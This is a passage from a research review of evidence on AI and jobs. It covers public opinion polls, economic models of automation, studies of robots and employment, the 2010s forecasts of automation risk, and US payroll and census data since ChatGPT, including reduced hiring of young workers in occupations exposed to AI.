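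Poorer people seem no more likely than richer people to expect AI to increase inequality, but they are more likely to worry about how it will affect them personally. In the ABC poll, similar majorities at all income levels saw a high risk of greater inequality. In YouGov's May poll, 56% of people with family incomes below $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

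Polls give mixed results on young adults' views of AI. In YouGov's May poll, 45% of adults under 30 thought it likely that AI would create gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of those aged 45 and over. They were also the age group most likely to be optimistic about AI's long-term effects, at 33%. In the ABC poll, though, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. In 2026, Gallup found that 47% of under-30s thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

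Pew's February 2026 survey also found young adults gloomier than older people about AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 37% expected a negative effect on themselves. Among people aged 50 and over, the figures were 37% and 28%. Both groups were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on themselves, by similar margins of 11 and nine points.

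The results for young people more likely differ because of how the polls choose respondents than because of what they ask. YouGov surveys volunteers, whose answers can be misleading for young adults, while Pew recruits its panel at random, so YouGov's finding that the young are more hopeful deserves less weight. YouGov's question about economic gains is also narrower than the general questions, so young people could be hopeful about the economy and gloomy about everything else, but that would not explain why they were also the most optimistic group about AI's long-term effects on society.

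The ABC poll, which offered no middle answer, also found people more positive about AI's effect on themselves than on society. Half said AI was good for them personally, and 57% said it was bad for society, so at least 7% of Americans hold both views. These people might, for example, find AI useful at work but expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor.

### Unrest and human connection

Only one question in these polls comes close to measuring whether people expect AI to turn them against one another. In the British survey, 22% of the public and 34% of university students said that AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest.

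Students were also more likely than the public to call AI positive for humanity (43% against 24%) and to be excited about new job opportunities (56% against 28%). They used AI more too, with 77% using it at least a few times a month, compared with 46% of workers. A group that uses AI more can therefore be both more enthusiastic about it and more afraid of unrest. But students also differ from the public in age and education, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using AI.

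The unrest question covers only unrest caused by rapid job losses, so respondents can't use it to say they expect resentment between workers and owners without riots, or conflict over something other than jobs. The survey was the first wave of a planned series, so it can't show whether fear of unrest is rising.

Polls on human connection find much more worry, but weaker bonds are not the same as social division. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of 1,505 US adults surveyed by Elon University in May 2026 said AI would weaken bonds between people, 33% "a lot" and 36% "somewhat". That could mean loneliness, or fewer conversations with colleagues and friends. People can grow apart without becoming hostile, and an angry movement against AI might bring its members closer together.

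AI users don't report much of this harm in their own lives. Among users of chatbots and similar tools in the Elon survey, 18% said AI had improved their social skills and 9% that it had worsened them. In Pew's February survey, 6% of all adults said chatbots helped their relationships, 7% that they hurt them and 35% that they did neither. Since about half of adults don't use chatbots, roughly one user in seven reported harm. So far, only 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship, the use that might replace human company most directly.

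The 69% could still be right despite these reports, because the question was about the future and users may not notice gradual changes in their own relationships. Someone who never uses a chatbot could also lose touch with a friend who has started confiding in one. But people tend to see AI's harms more readily in others than in themselves. In the British survey, 60% thought AI had damaged other people's ability to think, and only 27% thought it had damaged their own.

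None of these questions is about whether AI will reduce trust, participation or satisfaction with democracy, the usual measures of social cohesion. The share who call AI bad for society doesn't measure these either, since respondents might be thinking of lost jobs, hacked computers or data centres. The polls indicate a widespread belief that AI's gains will go to a few people, but the only evidence that people expect open conflict comes from one question in one country, where most respondents did not predict it.

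## Studies of robots, software and employment before generative AI

Long before ChatGPT, economists studying looms, computers and industrial robots found that employment does not reliably fall when machines can do people's work. The fear that AI will leave fewer jobs often starts from the idea that employers will stop paying people whose work a machine can do. Robots reduced employment in the parts of the United States most exposed to them, but in Germany new service jobs made up for lost factory jobs. In the nineteenth century, American cotton mills took on many more workers even though output per worker rose nearly 30-fold.

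### How automation removes work and brings it back

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) analyse automation by task instead of by job. In their model, every product requires a fixed set of tasks. People can do all of these tasks and robots can do some, and firms use robots for those when they cost less than workers.

Suppose making a chair takes 100 tasks, each costing the same, and people do 80 of them while robots do 20. Better robots then take over ten more. If the factory makes as many chairs as before, it needs workers for 70 tasks instead of 80, so it employs 12.5% fewer people. This fall in employment is called the displacement effect. In general, if robots do a share θ of the tasks and that share rises by a small amount dθ, employment falls by the proportion dθ ÷ (1 − θ), which here is 0.10 ÷ 0.80.

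The robots also make chairs cheaper. If they do the ten tasks at half the cost of human work, the cost of a chair drops by 5%. Customers buy more chairs or spend their savings on something else, and either way firms need more people for the tasks that robots can't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Employment in the chair factory would recover fully if sales rose by about 14%, since 80 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.14. (Buyers may also switch from other goods to the cheaper chairs, which moves jobs between industries.)

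The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the robot is than the worker. A robot that costs almost as much as a worker takes over the same ten tasks but barely lowers the price. Mediocre machines can therefore harm employment more than excellent ones that take over no more tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add a reinstatement effect, in which some new tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming the robots or designing chairs to order, bring labour back into production. According to *Automation and Taxation* (2021), lower prices and higher incomes can also enlarge the markets of other industries, which then hire more workers.

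The net effect on employment is the sum of all these changes and can be positive or negative.

### Why demand matters

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, uses a simpler model to work out when an industry that automates will gain jobs. If each worker makes A units, an industry with L workers produces A × L. If wages are the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on all their savings, the price is the wage divided by A, so a 20% rise in output per worker cuts the price by about 17%.

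How much more customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant and output per worker rises by a factor A, sales rise by a factor A^e. Dividing sales by output per worker gives the change in employment:

new employment ÷ old employment = A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

If A is 1.2 and e is 0.5, sales rise by about 10%, which is too little to keep everyone occupied, and employment falls by about 9%. With the same A and an e of 1.5, sales rise by 31% and employment rises by about 10%. If e is exactly 1, employment doesn't change. Machines could therefore take over the same share of tasks from two groups of workers, and one group could shrink while the other grew. Faster technical progress would not necessarily be worse for jobs, since it speeds up hiring wherever e is above 1.

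Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand for three American products, early and late in their history:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, most people owned little of it, and each price cut let them afford new uses, such as a second set of clothes and later curtains. Consumption of cotton cloth grew 100-fold in the nineteenth century, far more than output per worker. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts hardly raised sales, so better machines reduced employment. American makers of cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of that loss, especially since the mid-1990s.

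Bessen's model closely fits the history of all three industries, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a smooth curve can often be made to fit consumption that rises for a century and then levels off. He also chose industries that had already risen and declined. Nobody can predict the elasticity of demand for legal advice or software in 2030 from these figures.

The formula also leaves out several things that matter for AI. Machines cost money, so prices usually fall by less than output per worker rises. In the chair factory, where the price falls by 5%, employment would recover only if the elasticity were about 2.6. Firms with few competitors may keep the savings as profit. The formula doesn't cover jobs in other industries, the pay of workers who remain, or whether the people who lose jobs get the new ones. Bessen (2019) argues in *Automation and Jobs* that automation might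 not cause mass unemployment but may well force workers into disruptive moves to new industries and occupations.

The largest omission is complete automation, where a machine does every task in a job and higher sales therefore create no work for people. This has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He expected automation by AI to remain partial for 10 or 20 years because AI failed badly at many tasks that people do. That premise about AI's abilities has weakened considerably since 2018, and he did not extend his argument to a time when AI could replace many whole occupations.

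### Robots in American regions

Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on robots remains some of the strongest evidence that automation can reduce employment. It covers industrial robots, which firms can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 US commuting zones, areas within which people tend to both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots spread and from how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe, which was ahead of the United States. A zone full of car plants therefore counted as highly exposed, whether or not its own plants had bought robots. They used this measure rather than actual robot numbers because a factory might buy robots in response to local trouble,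 such as a labour dispute, which could make a simple comparison misleading.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. The figure includes jobs lost in shops and construction, because factory workers who lose their pay spend less locally. The losses were largest in manual factory occupations such as machinist, assembler and welder, and they found no offsetting growth in other occupations within the same zones.

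The main weakness of this design is that something else could have hurt the same industries in both the United States and Europe. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked several alternative explanations. The most exposed zones had followed similar trends to other zones between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, and the result held when they accounted for Chinese imports or excluded Detroit, the most exposed zone. Investment in computers and other equipment did not have the same negative effect on employment, so the finding should not be extended to all technology.

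The national loss was probably smaller than the local one, because car buyers everywhere benefit when robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, and shareholders across the country receive some of the profits. Allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the national share of people in work fell by 0.2 percentage points, a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. They urge more caution about this figure because it depends on assumptions about how regions trade with each other.

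The United States added about 120,000 robots in this period, so a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot would mean about 400,000 fewer jobs, or 0.3% of US employment. That loss is serious for the towns affected but hard to see in national figures. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

The employment effect was also about 40% smaller when they extended the period to 2014, while the wage effect was larger. They suggest that falling pay may have brought some of the jobs back. If so, counting only jobs could miss part of the damage to workers.

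### Results from other countries

Evidence from outside the United States shows less harm to total employment. In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour and did not significantly reduce total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell. An earlier version, which they summarised in *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, also found no significant change in total hours worked.

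This finding deserves less weight than the American one. "Not significant" means the data could not distinguish the effect from zero, so a modest loss or gain remains possible. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, also reanalysed the data and found effects on productivity and low-skilled work only when they compared industries with many robots to industries with hardly any, not when they compared the heavy users with one another. Car making differs from education or construction in many ways besides its robots, so the original results may partly reflect those differences.

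Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and three co-authors, compared German regions in much the same way as Acemoglu and Restrepo had compared American ones. An earlier version estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, for a total of roughly 275,000 between 1994 and 2014. But growth in service jobs in the same regions completely offset the loss.

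Dauth and his co-authors also tracked individual workers and found that people already employed in exposed plants became more likely to stay with their employer, often by moving to different tasks. The harm was mostly to young people entering the labour market, who had fewer factory jobs open to them. Some went to university instead of vocational training.

It is not clear why the two countries differed. German unions and works councils may have made layoffs harder. Another possible reason is that Germany makes many of the robots and machines that other countries buy. If either explanation is right, a machine's effect on employment depends partly on a country's institutions or trade, so results from one country may not apply to another.

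### Why firms that buy robots often grow

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the American regional evidence. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Those that adopted robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people on average. Firms that did not adopt robots lost many jobs.

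Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found the same pattern in France in *Competing with Robots* (2020). Of 55,390 manufacturing firms, 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015, and these firms expanded their workforce. But they took business from their competitors, where job losses were large enough that robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall.

The measured effect of robots on jobs depends on which firms and places a study covers. For example, two chair makers might each start with 100 workers. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 75. A study of only the first firm would find a gain of ten jobs. A study that used the second firm as a benchmark would find a gain of 35, because the robots also reduced employment at the benchmark firm. The industry as a whole has lost 15 jobs. A regional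 study would also count jobs lost at cafés where the laid-off workers used to spend money, and a national study would add any jobs created when customers elsewhere spent what they saved on cheaper chairs.

These researchers could all be right about what they measured. Only the national figure is comparable with a poll question about jobs in the country, and it is the hardest to estimate because we cannot observe the United States without robots. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review of the research, similarly notes that studies of some firms or industries cannot capture work that returns elsewhere in the economy. Successful firms are also more likely to buy robots, so some of the growth found in firm studies might have happened anyway.

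An employer's report that automation has allowed the firm to hire is therefore weak evidence about jobs in general, and so is a worker's account of seeing a robot replace a colleague.

### New kinds of work

Most evidence on robots covers about two decades, which may be too short for new occupations to develop. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and three co-authors, covers a much longer period by tracking the job titles that US census officials added to their index each decade. About 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

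People tend to overlook such jobs when they think about automation, because it is easier to picture a cashier losing her job than an occupation that does not exist yet. But the 60% cannot be read as the share of today's employment that technology created, since some new titles are narrower versions of old work and others came from higher incomes or an ageing population. The figure also covers 78 years, and someone who loses a job at 50 cannot wait that long for new occupations to appear.

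Until 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, more of it has been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, so a displaced clerk may not qualify for the new jobs or may have to take a pay cut. Autor and his co-authors used patents to distinguish technologies that help workers produce more from those that do their tasks for them. They found that technologies that help workers tended to create new specialties, while those that replace workers' tasks tended to slow the growth of new specialties.

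New work may not keep pace with displacement in future. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed slower US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. Autor and his co-authors found that automation had cut demand for labour more strongly in the past four decades than before, while the boost to demand from technologies that help workers had not grown to match.

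According to slides by Osborne, which draw on a 2014 study by Thor Berger and Carl Benedikt Frey, only 0.5% of the US workforce was employed in industries created in the twenty-first century. This figure is sometimes used as evidence that technology no longer creates jobs, but it covers little more than a decade and counts only jobs in new industries, such as online auctions. It excludes any new kind of job in an older industry, such as that of a data analyst in a hospital.

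### The forecasts of the 2010s

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave the best-known estimate of jobs at risk, putting 47% of US employment in a high-risk category. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations they felt confident about as automatable or not, depending on whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks involved given enough data. They then trained an algorithm on these labels and nine characteristics of the work, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations in their data could be automated. They counted occupations above 70% as high risk.

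When Frey and Osborne trained the algorithm on half of the experts' labels, it predicted the other half well. This shows that the experts judged consistently, but they could still have been wrong about the future. The estimate concerned what machines could do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance.

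Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They used workers' own survey reports of their tasks to estimate how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then recalculated the risk for each person. By this method, only 9% of US workers had a risk of automation above 70%. The average share across 21 countries was also 9%, with the lowest in South Korea (6%) and the highest in Austria (12%).

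Frey and Osborne estimated a 98% probability of automation for bookkeeping and accounting clerks and 92% for retail salespeople. But only 24% of the clerks and 4% of the salespeople do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact.

The 9% figure is more realistic about how jobs vary, but Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any mistakes by the original experts carried over and the figure isn't an independent check. Their method also moved many people from the extremes of estimated risk towards the middle, and a different cutoff would have changed the result. Face-to-face contact may be less of a barrier to automation than it seems, because a shop can install self-service checkouts that remove the need for conversation.

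In Germany, the revised estimate was close to what workers themselves expected. Arntz and colleagues put 12% of workers at high risk, and 13% of employees in a government survey thought it likely that machines would replace them. Only the totals are similar, so the employees who expected to be replaced may not have been the ones at high risk.

Neither 47% nor 9% was a forecast of job losses, though many people read the 47% figure that way. On that reading, more than 60 million American jobs would be lost. Frey and Osborne counted about 143 million US jobs in 2010, about 138 million of them in the 702 occupations they studied. In October 2026, about 163.6 million people were employed. The two counts use different methods, but employment clearly did not collapse. However, Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, and employment might have grown faster without automation.

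Employment grew in some of the occupations they marked as high-risk and shrank in others. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey, the number of telemarketers fell from nearly 300,000 in May 2010 to fewer than 100,000 in May 2023, and the numbers of bookkeeping clerks and retail salespeople each fell by roughly a tenth. But the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.5 million to 2 million, and the number of accountants and auditors from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million. Factors other than automation also affected each of these jobs. Online shopping reduced the need for shop staff and increased the need for drivers, and call blocking made telemarketing less profitable.

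Frey and Osborne expected the next wave of automation to fall mainly on low-paid and less educated workers. They thought work requiring creativity or social intelligence, such as mathematics, would remain safe for at least a decade or two. Generative AI now writes, programs and proves theorems, so their ranking of occupations is a poor guide to the jobs most exposed to it.

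## Payroll, unemployment and layoff records since ChatGPT

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, US employment records show no sign of a general loss of jobs to AI. But employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties into occupations where AI can do much of the work, and economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

### The jobs figures for November 2026

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, as Brown reported in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government lowered its estimates of job growth from 60,000 to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October. A loss of 6,000 is well within the survey's margin of error, so employment probably barely changed in November.

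Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people that month, according to Rainey, who quotes economists with opposite views of the news. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks the economy can't add many jobs because most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees a "low hire, low fire" economy. Both could be right about different groups of people, and neither explanation requires AI.

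The losses by industry don't look like the result of AI either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000. Chatbots can do little of the work in hotels and warehouses. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by heavy investment in AI. Some jobs in the national total therefore exist because companies are building AI, and these could disappear if the investment slowed.

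### Unemployment by occupation

A national total can hide losses in a few occupations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, divides US workers into fifths by their occupation's exposure to AI. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed fifth.

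In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) similarly found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. They are economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They used a different measure, an index of observed exposure that combines what language models could do in theory with what people use Claude for.

Atkinson and Yamco explain that this kind of comparison can miss people whom AI keeps out of an occupation. The government's household survey records an unemployed person's most recent occupation, not the one they want. If AI prevents a computer science graduate from finding work as a programmer, and she then loses a job in a café, she counts as an unemployed café worker. Unemployment could even appear to rise in the least exposed occupations because of losses in the most exposed ones.

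The unemployment rate for recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. That figure covers graduates in all fields, so it can't show whether AI is responsible.

### Young workers in ADP's payroll records

The best-known evidence of harm to young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, revised August 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms that together employ over 26 million US workers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and includes only full-time workers under 70. About 30% of the records had no job title, and the economists filled many of these gaps with the title recorded for the same worker in another month.

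Their main exposure measure, from Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, uses GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software. The second measure is the share of conversations with Claude that concern an occupation's tasks. It separates automation, where people hand the task to Claude, from complementary use, where Claude helps them do it.

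Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no widespread displacement. Employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The results for workers aged 22 to 25 were much worse. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, their employment fell by about 11%, while in the other three fifths it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in each group in November 2022, there were 89 in the exposed occupations by June 2026 and 110 in the others. Had the exposed occupations kept pace, they too would have had 110. The shortfall is:

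1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 0.19, or 19%

This 19% gap, the study's headline number, combines an 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations with growth elsewhere. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

Total employment of young people at these firms hardly fell. The exposed occupations accounted for about 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022, so the overall change was roughly:

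0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%

This kind of gap can also count the same person twice. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten people who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The exposed group then has 90 workers and the other has 110, so the exposed group is 18% smaller even though no young person is out of work. The real figures look rather like this example, but employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 5% to 16% in every age group, with no clear pattern by age. If many young people had moved into those occupations, their employment there should have grown noticeably faster than that of other age groups, and it didn't.

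The gap has widened since the economists first reported it. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, so 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a trend.

Reduced hiring explains the gap better than layoffs do. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Hiring rates also fell in both groups, but after 2022 they fell further for young workers in exposed occupations.

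The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. When the economists included automation, complementary use and overall use in one calculation, only automation had a clear link to lower employment among the youngest workers. Employment growth for 22–25-year-olds was about 10% lower in occupations with an automation score one standard deviation higher. This link weakened steadily with age. Complementary use was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This is the paper's most direct evidence that AI is involved, although it relies on data from one company's users and on Claude's classification of their conversations.

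Firms seem to have adjusted headcount more than pay. Base salaries changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The records don't include bonuses, overtime or shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present these results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of AI's effect. Among other differences, exposed occupations employ more graduates, pay better and are easier to do from home, and each of these could have affected employment after 2022 even without AI.

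The economists tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows the change in employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018. The margins of error are for 95% confidence, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 | Margin of error |
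|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 points | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8 points | ±11 |

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference, halving the gap and leaving it too imprecise to distinguish confidently from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have harmed young graduates. The adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, because generative AI is especially good at the written knowledge that universities teach. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors treat the results with and without the adjustment as a range. They also found the gap in occupations where fewer than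 30% of workers have a degree, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

Interest rates are a serious rival explanation because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR describes two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations was already declining in those months, which ChatGPT cannot have caused. But young workers continued to lose ground long after rates had peaked, and occupations with high exposure to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than, for example, construction. That measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

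Pandemic hiring may account for part of the decline. Compared with the least exposed fifth, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by about November 2022, and the other 17 came later. If firms were only correcting for overhiring, the decline should have stopped when the old level returned, or soon after. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference, so the technology industry's hiring spree doesn't fully explain the gap.

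Remote work could discourage firms from hiring beginners, who learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much of the apparent link between AI and early-career hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied a similar method to ADP's payroll records and still found a link with AI. It is not clear which data are the better guide.

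According to SIEPR, when the earlier version of the ADP study adjusted for some of these other influences, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. That timing makes AI a more plausible cause, since by then more firms were using it and it could do more. AI's contribution was probably small in 2022 and 2023 and larger afterwards, but the data don't allow a precise estimate of its share.

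The ADP firms are also not typical of the country, since they are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's records but two in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The survey's figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau adjusts its survey for immigration.

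Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices when they account for overall changes in each firm's hiring. The 19% is therefore best read as applying to the ADP firms, and the shortfall is probably smaller among young Americans in exposed occupations overall.

### The same gap in public records

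ADP's individual records are confidential, so evidence from public sources is an important check. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau examined government employment records and found that exposed industries employed and hired fewer young workers. Interest rates explained little of the difference. These records cover a far wider range of employers than ADP's, but they list workers' industries rather than their occupations, so a bank's cleaners count as just as exposed as its analysts.

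Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the same census records to examine how unusual the pattern is. They found that by the end of 2025, employment of 22–24-year-olds in exposed industries had fallen about 16% behind other industries, after subtracting any such change among workers aged 35 to 44. They then applied the same classification to periods before generative AI existed and found shortfalls of about 15% and 18% in the years around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

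Young people in these industries evidently suffer whenever firms stop recruiting, whatever the reason. But the recent shortfall came without a recession, and it is larger than Meng and Chen usually found in such periods. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier episodes, whereas recently their employment seems to have held steady or grown. AI could explain this difference between younger and older workers, but so could a general reluctance to hire or fire anyone.

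The household survey gives weaker support. Meng and Chen calculated a shortfall of about 12% from its data up to September 2026, but the number of young people in exposed occupations had hardly changed. When they weighted small and large groups of workers equally, the shortfall shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant.

Atkinson and Yamco, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, worked out what the decline could mean for national unemployment. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share working in the most exposed third of occupations slipped from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This age group makes up about 9% of the labour force. Even if everyone behind that 0.9-point decline had become unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only:

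0.9 points × 0.09 ≈ 0.1 points

The decline comes mostly from young people entering the labour force, for example from university. They have become less likely to find a job in their first month, except in occupations with low exposure to AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory also found slower hiring of young workers. People aged 22 to 25 became about 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations, relative to other occupations. The result is barely statistically significant, and some of the missing recruits may have kept their existing jobs or chosen other careers. (TechInformed reports that Anthropic had to correct a chart in the paper that had swapped the labels for the most exposed and unexposed groups.)

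These studies are only partly independent of one another, because several use the household survey and most use the Eloundou ratings in some form. If those ratings actually measure office work done by graduates, all the studies could be detecting the same problem in graduate recruitment and attributing it to AI.

### Firms that use AI, and evidence from Europe

Researchers can avoid that problem by finding out which firms or workers have adopted AI. The results so far conflict. Using American CVs and job advertisements, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. A study of business customers of the payments company Ramp found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms bought AI tools. Meng and Chen also cite research linking the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

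As with robots, national employment could rise or fall even when the firms that adopt AI grow. But these studies show that adopting AI does not always lead a firm to hire fewer beginners.

According to a SIEPR review, only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's business survey report that AI has had any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. The review also notes that employment in coding-heavy jobs is still growing, though more slowly than before, and that job ads for software developers have risen faster over the past year than ads for other occupations. Software development is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, so a lasting recovery there would weaken the case that AI is permanently reducing demand for human workers.

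Some of the strongest evidence that AI has not affected jobs or pay comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' use of AI to records of their employers, employment and pay. SIEPR reports that AI changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. According to Meng and Chen, the Danish researchers also found no decline in early-career jobs specific to workplaces that had adopted AI. This evidence is more direct than a comparison of occupations by their exposure to AI, but it comes from a small country with its own labour institutions, and effects on people who were never hired would be hard to trace through the firms that use AI.

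British evidence looks more like the American pattern. Bouke Klein Teeselink's *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025) found reduced hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United Kingdom, according to SIEPR. The decline there also began in 2022, so it is similarly unclear whether AI started it.

Meng and Chen report that in France, young people in jobs highly exposed to AI have seen less hiring but also fewer terminations of permanent contracts. This pattern fits employers recruiting less better than it fits firms replacing their current staff with AI. California may be an exception, as Brynjolfsson and his co-authors mention suggestive evidence from unemployment insurance claims there that exposed workers with college degrees faced more layoffs.

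### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. That growth would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual number of about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

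Of the roughly 1.5 million "missing jobs", about 700,000 are a fall in white-collar employment from April 2023. The other 800,000 never existed, but the economy would have added them if it had kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. Most Americans, however, would probably understand "missing jobs" as jobs that people have lost.

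The estimate depends heavily on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The US workforce has grown more slowly since immigration dropped, so one would expect fewer new jobs of every kind. White-collar employment also began to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, too early for AI to have done much. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

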